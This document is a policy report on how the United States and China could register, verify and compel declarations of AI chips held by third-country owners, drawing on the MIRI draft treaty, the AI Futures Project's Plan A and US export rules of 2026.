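# Monitoring and enforcing US–China arrangements on AI compute when a compute owner cannot be pressed to declare

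## What the United States and China have agreed, and why compute owners matter

AI compute consists of the specialized chips, and the data centers that house them, that companies and governments use to train and run large AI models. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers using a very large body of data, and for the biggest models it uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users requires additional chips. A developer without these chips cannot compete with the leading developers, so many proposals to limit or monitor advanced AI through international agreements begin with the hardware.

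In 2026 the United States and China renewed their talks on AI risk, and their presidents discussed it at three meetings. The two governments now have a dialogue and an agreement to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither has published any commitment to tell the other how many AI chips it has. Any such commitment would be only as reliable as the information chip owners provide, and some of those owners are under governments that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

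### Why chips and not algorithms or data

Compute is easier to monitor than algorithms or data. Someone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a memory stick and leave the original in place, and no inspector can search a country and conclude that it has no copy. A chip is a physical object that can only be in one place at a time. Sales records exist because a handful of firms design the most advanced chips and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. A large data center is also hard to hide from a power company or a satellite, because its chips use so much electricity and give off so much heat.

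Chips, unlike algorithms, can also be added up. Analysts convert different chip models into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (data-center processors that went on sale in 2022) with the same computing power. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent.

Even so, chips are hard to count. A few hundred chips in a warehouse use less power than many factories do, and sales records help only the country whose firms made the sale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under US license, while China builds up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American sales records don't cover chips that Chinese firms design, make and install at home.

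Chips may also be the wrong thing to monitor. When the AI Futures Project, a US research group, announced its plan for a US–China deal on compute, one commenter objected that researchers who keep publishing freely may find a learning method efficient enough to produce a superhuman system on modest hardware. Limits on giant clusters would then do little more than delay such a system. Another commenter thought small labs were unlikely to make such a discovery and estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress itself depends on scale, though this figure is only one person's guess in a forum thread. The objection still matters for counting chips, because the less hardware a dangerous system needs, the fewer missing chips an arrangement can tolerate.

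### Owner, operator, user, host state

Four different parties can be said to "have" a chip. The compute owner holds legal title to it and may be a company, a state body or a person. The operator runs the data center, keeps the power on, controls who enters the building and holds the logs. The user decides what the chip computes, often over the internet from another continent. The host state is the country where the chip is located, and its police and courts are the ones that can force entry to the data center.

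Often one company fills the first three roles, as when a large American technology firm trains its own model in its own data center. But suppose an investment fund in the Gulf buys ten thousand chips, places them with a Singaporean operator in a Malaysian data center, and rents them to a Chinese developer. The fund knows what it bought, the operator knows what is plugged in, and only the developer knows for certain what the chips are computing. Malaysia can compel the operator but may have no power over the fund, and it may not care. The US government already has to deal with such arrangements. Its chip rule of November 16, 2026 covers overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, because a ban on shipping chips to China does not stop a Chinese company from using them elsewhere.

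In this report, a declaration is a formal statement of how many AI chips an owner holds, what type they are and where they are. Verification means checking, through inspection, records, technical devices or intelligence, that declarations are true and complete. Completeness is usually harder to check. An inspector can compare the racks in a declared data center with the paperwork, but cannot tell from an accurate list of ten sites whether there is an eleventh.

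Leverage is a government's ability to make an owner better off declaring than refusing, by threat or by reward. The government that wants a declaration may well not be the one with leverage over the owner.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit to China by a US president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no agenda or date for the dialogue.

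The argument in Washington for such talks was modest. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government can want such insight without wanting an agreement.

The first of the renewed talks took place in September, as part of the trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At talks before that month's summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

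President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments published results on the 26th. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It also announced a bilateral channel for incidents, but did not define "incident". China announced the same dialogue and channel in a short Xinhua bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). The two militaries are also to have a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though China's one-page statement contained few details.

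The two announcements differ in one term. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Researchers, and the proposals described below, use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI far more capable than any human. Readers who confuse the two senses will think the presidents agreed to discuss much more than they did.

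In a speech on November 10, Bessent said what the United States expected from the next round. The two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would have a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither pre-release testing nor human judgment, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

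Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. The meeting produced two results on AI, both supported by thin public evidence. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the minor outlet BigGo Finance, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favored at least some minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" means. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

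The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi's general phrase is compatible with what Bessent described, but the specific commitment has been reported only by the American side. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

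Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still announced no separate date for the exchange due in November, EconoTimes reported, and no English-language report of a separate session seems to have followed. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the exchange may have consisted only of the leaders' own conversation, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

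Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen the same day, and the three issued a joint declaration on United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies, the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. The meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). It was an obvious occasion for the United States or China to propose including Russian chips in a future arrangement, but nothing published suggests that either did.

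### What these steps do not contain

As of early December 2026, no published US–China agreement requires either government or any company to declare AI chips, or provides for inspections of data centers. There is also no penalty for concealment, since no party yet has to reveal anything. The two governments may have private understandings that go further, but an owner in a third country has no reason to act on an unannounced commitment.

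Even the incident channel is mostly unbuilt. EconoTimes noted that public statements leave open who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident and what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Even if the two sides fixed all of that, they would still have no count of chips. An alert goes out after something has happened, and the sender chooses what to put in it, so a government could use the channel in good faith for years without disclosing a single data center. Exchanges on testing concern models, which anyone can copy, rather than chips. The talks might plausibly build a habit of sharing information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested starting with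 limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could slow even those. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips is among the most sensitive technical information it could share, so it would probably come late in any such sequence.

### What each government says it wants

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated most clearly what the United States would not accept after the September summit. He wrote that the United States is committed to dialogue, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control", as quoted by Stan. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times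 reported. Bessent called the lead of American labs the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Chinese officials speak more favorably of AI "governance" than US officials do. Guo said in May that the two countries, as leading AI powers, need to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance for the benefit of the international community. In Shenzhen, Xi called for risk prevention and human control. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

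"Improving governance" commits China to no particular measure, and a state can favor governance in general while refusing to let foreigners count its chips. Kratsios's position doesn't rule out a deal between the two governments, since a bilateral treaty is not global governance. But once the two governments need information from owners in third countries, they need either more signatories or a joint effort to press outsiders, and either begins to resemble the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

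### Two proposals that go further

Two groups outside government have described in detail what a compute arrangement could look like. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and which earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. Plan A is a story about the coming years, presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan centers on a verified deal between the two countries on AI compute. The AI Futures Project also sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, and concedes that it might be better.

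The MIRI draft agreement came earlier, in November 2025. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned that AI more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Unlike the AI Futures Project's scenario, it is written as a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead other states in halting the development of superintelligence. Like Plan A, the draft has no official standing.

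### The chips outside the bargain

If the two governments signed an agreement of this kind, each could order the owners and operators on its own soil to declare their chips. Each would also have some power over its own companies' chips abroad, though the host state would have a say. Neither government could simply order a declaration of chips that are located in a third country and belong to a third-country company or state.

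Those chips matter to the bargain for two reasons. First, their owner might train the systems that the signatories have agreed not to train, and each signatory would then get less safety than it expected in return for what it gave up. Second, the chips can make the signatories doubt each other even if both are keeping their word. An American official looking at an undeclared data center in a country friendly to China cannot easily tell whether the users are local or Chinese, and a Chinese official would have the same doubt about one in a country friendly to the United States.

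Sometimes one of the two governments can press an owner to declare its compute, using chip sales or loans as leverage. This is harder with Russia, because the United States has already used most of its leverage there, and China may have some left but not want to use it to get Russian chips counted.

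## Deciding who must declare what

Before Washington or Beijing can press an owner to declare its chips, the two governments have to agree on which chips count, how many in one place trigger the duty to declare, who files, what the register records and who may read it. No official text specifies any of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) specifies nearly all of it in Article V of the MIRI draft agreement and gives reasons for most of the choices, so it is the natural text to work through.

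### Which chips count

The draft defines AI chips broadly, as chips designed mainly for AI work plus any other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for it. It lists GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computing), TPUs (Google's equivalent) and NPUs (the small AI processors in many phones and laptops).

A wide definition makes sense because a list of named products goes out of date and designers can build something that falls just outside it. Huawei has recently overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An American drafter who started from Nvidia's catalog would miss the largest source of Chinese compute.

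Read literally, the draft would also require a warehouse of new phones to be declared. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They leave the exact wording to an annex and rely mainly on the size threshold to determine what must be declared.

Plan A exempts consumer devices. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending the plan, argues that training one frontier model on linked phones and personal computers would take an estimated 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world, and that no government could enlist that many in secret. The plan would revisit the exemption if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double. The exemption seems right for now, because phones would add billions of entries to a register but almost no usable computing power.

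The draft measures compute in H100-equivalents, each defined as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, so an H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Anyone can calculate TPP from a chip's data sheet, but data sheets overstate the performance of some chips more than others. Epoch AI warns that Huawei's rated figures may not reflect real-world performance, so a register based on ratings could overstate China's working compute.

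### The size that triggers a declaration

Under Article V, the duty begins when a set of chips, which Scher and colleagues call a covered chip cluster, exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing power or memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip servers in a building are just within the limit, but if a third is added, all 24 chips must be registered. One of Nvidia's large GB200 racks exceeds the limit by itself. An owner cannot stay under the limit by spreading chips among several buildings if the chips have fast connections between them or work together on one task, because the draft still treats them as one cluster.

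The number 16 comes from training times. The draft allows anyone to train a model with up to 10^22 operations without asking, and bans training runs above 10^24. Sixteen H100s, busy half the time at 8-bit precision (about twice as fast as 16-bit), perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they would reach the first limit in 7.3 days and the second in two years, so an owner just below the threshold could break the ban, but only very slowly.

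This calculation holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop from 16 to about 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two to give the same protection. Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts AI research. An arrangement that counted chips but did not restrict research would have to keep lowering the threshold and give someone the authority to do so. In the draft, the head of a new Coalition Technical Body can change the threshold immediately if delay poses a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

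Small sites are harder to detect, which is a reason to set a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. At 1,000 it is unclear, and below 100 detection may become quite difficult. A threshold of 16 would therefore require many declarations that the other side has little chance of checking from outside. It would still have some legal value, because any larger undeclared cluster that is found would be a clear violation, whatever its purpose.

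Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged version that would include sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They note that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Even so, a first US–China register would probably do better to start near 10,000, where each government can use its own intelligence to detect false entries, and then lower the threshold.

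As drafted, Article V allows 120 days from entry into force to locate and inventory every covered cluster and consolidate them all in declared facilities. The first register is due by the same date. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters may have to move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely. Finding the large sites could take days or weeks, while consolidation may require new buildings, so a shared deadline either delays the search unnecessarily or leaves too little time for consolidation.

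### Owner, operator, user or host state

Article V requires each state party to register the clusters "within their jurisdiction", and each state may decide how to get the information from companies. An advantage of putting the duty on states is that they have police and courts. But "jurisdiction" can mean a state's territory or its authority over its own companies wherever they operate, and the article does not specify which.

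Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and the data centers that house the chips to register with their government and submit to inspection. Buyers would also need permission to resell. The factory is the best place to begin, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A government that records each chip as it leaves the production line doesn't have to rely on a later owner to declare it.

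However, factory records start too late to cover chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that new production will not soon make these older chips irrelevant, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

The duty to declare could also fall on whoever uses the compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Both also co-wrote Plan A, but this scheme is for companies, not treaties. Its weak point is any compute that never enters the database. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that unmonitored compute can be used to get around essentially any limit on AI research.

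### A Singaporean owner, a Malaysian site and a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Singapore company owns a data center in Malaysia with 20,000 H100-equivalents, runs it through a Malaysian subsidiary and rents all of it to a Chinese firm. Malaysian sites are big enough for such a case to matter. Epoch AI lists DayOne Nusajaya, in the state of Johor, as the fifth-largest known AI data center by power, at 473 megawatts.

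| Who must declare | If only the US and China have joined | If Singapore and Malaysia have joined too |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Missed | Counted once, by Singapore |
| Operator | Missed | Counted once, by Malaysia |
| Host state | Missed | Counted once, by Malaysia |
| User | Counted once, by China | Counted once, by China |
| Owner and host state | Missed | Counted twice |
| Owner and user | Counted once, by China | Counted twice |

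This choice already arises in private tallies of compute. Epoch AI's ownership totals for China exclude the offshore cloud compute that Chinese companies rent, so they would not include this site. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* charts chips by owner or operator and lists renters separately so that no chip appears twice.

Counting some chips twice can hide the fact that others are missing. Suppose factory records show a million chips and the declarations also add up to a million. If the declarations count the Malaysian site's 20,000 chips twice, another 20,000 are missing, but nobody has a reason to look for them because the totals match. Article V uses "jurisdiction" loosely enough that Singapore could declare the site's chips because it has jurisdiction over the company, while Malaysia declares them because it has jurisdiction over the building. Each country could equally leave the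 declaration to the other, so that neither declares the chips.

The table also shows that when only the United States and China have joined, the user rule is the only one that covers the site, because Beijing can give orders to the Chinese tenant. That is a good reason to have a user rule, provided that nobody adds the usage reported under it to the count of chips. Twenty thousand chips running all year supply about 175 million GPU-hours. If the tenant reports using 120 million, the other 55 million were either used by someone else or left idle, and an inspector can ask which. Only one party should declare the chips, preferably the host state if it has joined, and the entry should name the owner, operator and user.

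Nvidia may end up keeping its own register. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), it plans to require location checks from cloud firms outside the United States that rent out AI chips, but has given no start date. If the Malaysian site held Nvidia chips, such a check could reveal the site even though neither Malaysia nor Singapore had signed anything. But the records would belong to an American company, so Beijing would have little reason to accept them as a neutral count, and they would not cover Huawei's chips.

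### What the register records

Article V lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the connections between them. The connections determine whether the chips can work together on one large training run. Serial numbers prevent double counting, because the same number in a Singaporean and a Malaysian entry means both entries refer to one chip. States must send an updated register at least every 90 days.

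The list of fields does not include the names of the owner, the operator or the user. This omission matters a good deal when the chips are in a third country and someone has to work out whom to press for a declaration, though it may not matter much when a state is responsible for everything on its territory.

Asking where the chips came from would be riskier. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. A holder of such chips has no lawful sales record, so an honest answer about their purchase would be evidence of a crime under US law. If the register is meant to produce a complete count, it should not ask for purchase records.

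Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START I treaty, which limited American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms, as a precedent. Under a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams, the two sides told each other where all their declared strategic arms were. Article V likewise requires coordinates, but not diagrams. That seems a mistake, because an inspector with a floor plan can tell whether a hall has been added since the last visit.

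The bigger difference is that AI chips number in the millions and mostly belong to companies. Colossus 2, a single data center in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s by Epoch AI's count. START I capped each side at 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, all owned and operated by that side's government, so each government could fill in its list from its own military records. A government listing AI chips has to collect most of its entries from private owners who may have reasons to leave some out.

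START I also entered into force only in 1994, three years after it was signed. Article V's 120 days begin only at entry into force, so a similar delay would give owners plenty of time to remove chips from a cluster before the first register was due.

### Transfers and broken chips

A register of chips is only useful if it is updated when they move. Under Article V, states give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international. The body must approve the transfer before it happens, and inspectors may watch it.

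The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, once wrote a slower but much narrower rule. It required certain pre-approved companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, but no notice for moves within a country. The rule was part of a January 2025 framework on the spread of AI chips that BIS has since rescinded, as the policy memo *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance* notes.

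Fourteen days is probably enough for inspectors to reach a loading dock, but the word "any" makes the transfer clause too broad. The declaration duty starts above 16 H100-equivalents, while the transfer clause has no minimum size. Read literally, it would require international approval before a university could move one server across campus. This would produce so many notices that the important ones would be easy to miss. A narrower rule, covering moves into or out of declared clusters and all moves across borders, would catch nearly everything that matters.

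Article V treats a dead chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, since otherwise the easiest way to hide a working chip would be to report it as broken. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* guessed that most AI chips fail within about five years. If so, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 55 a day, or nearly 5,000 between one 90-day update and the next, and the destruction of each would have to be supervised. In practice, operators would have to store dead chips in sealed rooms and let inspectors witness their destruction in batches.

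### Who may read it

Under START I, the two parties shared site coordinates with each other but kept them secret from the public. In the MIRI draft, the register goes to the technical body, which answers to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A third country such as Malaysia would hand over the location of its clusters without any assurance of seeing everyone else's. A Malaysian minister could reasonably complain that this, unlike START I, is not an exchange between equals.

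Publishing the register would answer that complaint and let more people check it. Outsiders have had only a partial view so far, since the public dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) captured just 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If the register were public, an electrician or a rival company could notice that a building they know is missing from it. Plan A goes partway by requiring data centers that train AI models to post basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database.

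The argument for secrecy is that attackers could use a list of coordinates to choose targets. Scher and colleagues say one benefit of consolidation is that parties could more easily disable a persistent violator's chips. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the powers go further and deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Governments that accept such a threat from each other won't want to face it from armed groups with drones as well. A workable compromise would be to publish national totals and the names of large commercial sites, and to share exact coordinates and floor plans only among the parties.

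Access to the register also doesn't settle what anyone does after reading it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply to Plan A, objects that the plan details how to make compute visible to governments but includes no decision procedures. The MIRI draft does include them, but its council acts only by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block a response.

### Plan A's coverage target

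Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites", according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). A whitesite is a declared data center open to auditors, unlike a covert "black site".

The two proposals would allow very different amounts of missing compute, though the size of the difference depends on which total the percentage applies to. The five largest data centers by compute on Epoch AI's list together hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. For those five alone, 1.5% would be about 65,000 H100-equivalents, some 4,000 times the MIRI threshold, and 1.5% of the world's stock would be considerably more.

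They can differ this much because they have different aims. Plan A lets AI development continue slowly in the open. One of its authors argued in reply to comments that a covert project with about 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage over rivals who are also advancing, but conceded that it might gain an advantage under a full halt. The MIRI draft proposes a halt, so every unregistered cluster matters more under it.

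### Armed forces and intelligence services

Within the two countries, the hardest chips to register are those owned by their militaries and intelligence agencies. Article V makes no exception for them. It requires all covered clusters to be registered and kept at sites open to physical inspection, for instance within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. Even a single modern rack on a warship would violate the inspection requirement.

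Exempting all defense ministry data centers would make an agreement easier to sign, but either government could then remove a data center from the register by transferring it to the ministry.

Arms control has a technique for sites like these called managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see by covering equipment, turning off screens or choosing the route. At a declared military data center, inspectors could count the racks, read serial numbers, compare them with factory records and leave cameras at the doors to detect chips being removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states could begin this kind of counting immediately, given access to the building.

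With the screens off and the network off limits, inspectors could not learn what the chips were computing, so they could not tell a banned training run from a weather forecast. The MIRI draft would require far more than a count of chips. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would first have to give inspectors access to all the code and data, and it is hard to imagine the US National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart agreeing to that. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that technical tools that might confirm a chip's use without exposing secrets aren't ready to deploy.

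Remote location checks suit military sites better than commercial ones because they are imprecise. Their best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. That makes it hard to find a warehouse in Johor, but an air force might prefer the imprecision, since the check would confirm that registered chips were still in the right region without identifying the building.

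Who declares also matters when an intelligence service rents from a commercial cloud company. The company, as owner, would declare its number of chips without naming the customer, but a declaration by the user would expose the service. Classified users would therefore need an exemption from the rule that users declare, but the chips they rent would still be counted.

Chips inside weapons are a separate problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that governments could verify many AI agreements with existing means, but that detailed rules on AI devices in weapons face severe political obstacles. The 16-chip threshold avoids most of this difficulty because a single drone carries far less computing power than that. But a depot full of drones might exceed the threshold, so the annex would have to exclude them explicitly.

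For data centers, the most likely bargain is a classified annex in which each side declares the total computing power of its military and intelligence clusters and opens a few sites to managed access. The other side could not confirm the total, but it could check the figure against its own intelligence. If it found a large cluster that would push the total above the declared figure, that would be evidence of a false declaration.

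## Pressing owners to declare their chips

The simplest way for a government to get declarations is to require every owner on its territory to report its chips, and to fine, jail or shut down those that refuse. To press owners abroad, it has to make access to things they need, such as new chips, repairs or dollars, conditional on reporting. The United States has spent years building tools that restrict such access, but it built them to keep chips away from China and has never used them to fill a register shared with China.

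### Reporting laws at home

The United States once came close to requiring declarations. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any very large computing cluster they acquired, with its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished the rule.

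The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The maximum fine is about a third of the price of one H100, so only the prison term would worry an executive. A law written for a chip register would work better if it fined owners for each undeclared chip, so that the penalty rose with the number hidden.

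A reporting law works well on owners with offices, staff and bank accounts in the country that passes it. A US law can also cover an American company's data center in Malaysia, because the parent company is accountable for it. But it gives Washington no way to press a Singaporean owner that does no business in the United States.

### Disclosure as the price of a license

Export licenses reach further because BIS can refuse to let a chip leave the country until the exporter has explained who will hold it and who will use it. The exporter then questions its customer, since it loses the sale if the customer won't answer, and BIS only has to read the application.

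The clearest example in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 15, 2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews case by case some chip sales to China that it previously presumed it would refuse. To get approval, the exporter must show that the sale will not divert factory capacity from similar chips for American users and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

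The January rule also makes the exporter list the remote users the buyer intends to serve in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, including users elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is in one of those places. If a Chinese cloud company wants to buy Nvidia H200s and plans to rent some of them to a Russian bank, the exporter must name the bank to BIS. A US rule therefore already requires some information about Russian use of compute in China, but only for the licensed chips and only for users the buyer has in mind when the exporter applies. A Russian company running its own chips in Moscow would not be on the list.

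This kind of disclosure also depends on the buyer wanting the chips. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, and a company that orders none doesn't have to disclose anything.

### The November 2026 rule

For years a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could legally rent one. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but whether a shipment needs a license now depends partly on who will rent the chips.

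The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS takes comments and considers changes. Under its main provision, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a country needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia). The provision applies wherever the data center is located. Officials decide applications case by case.

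"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has 15,824 TPP, so an operator exceeds the threshold with its 759th H100. Nvidia's GB200 racks each hold 72 newer chips at about 40,000 TPP per chip, so four racks fall just under the threshold and five exceed it.

The November threshold of 758 H100s is about 47 times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. At the rate assumed for that draft, a tenant with 758 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, while the draft's threshold was meant to make this take two years. The November threshold may suit a rule meant to keep Chinese developers from renting large clusters, but it would be much too high for a register under a halt.

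An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between two halls or across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without any operator needing a license. The developer would struggle to combine those chips in one large training run. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count the sites together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

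The duty also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant share of them to a Chinese company, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license at that point. This applies even if the party now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server. US export law often exempts foreign products with only a small American component, but BIS allows no such exemption here.

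Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily repossess chips in Johor, so it threatens to restrict the operator's future purchases.

The only exemption by use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. Operators need no license for these because, BIS reasons, they don't pose the same national security threat. But the same chips can also train language models, and a license officer would have to take the operator's word for how they were used. The exemption also leaves a gap in any count of chips, because even a very large cluster can qualify.

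### Five countries and a reporting condition

Under the second main provision, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They need the license even if no one has shown that a Chinese tenant is involved. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

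Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt in all five countries if the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster adds that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them. These reports are the nearest thing in the rule to a standing declaration, but they cover the owners that Washington could most easily have ordered to report anyway. Malaysian and Singaporean owners normally disclose when they apply for a license, so their regular disclosures stop when they stop buying.

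BIS also threatens the host states. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the United States could respond with penalties such as import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in its export control system. It could also cut off the individual people and companies involved. A Malaysian minister who doesn't care who rents a data center in Johor may start to care if furniture exports to the United States are at risk.

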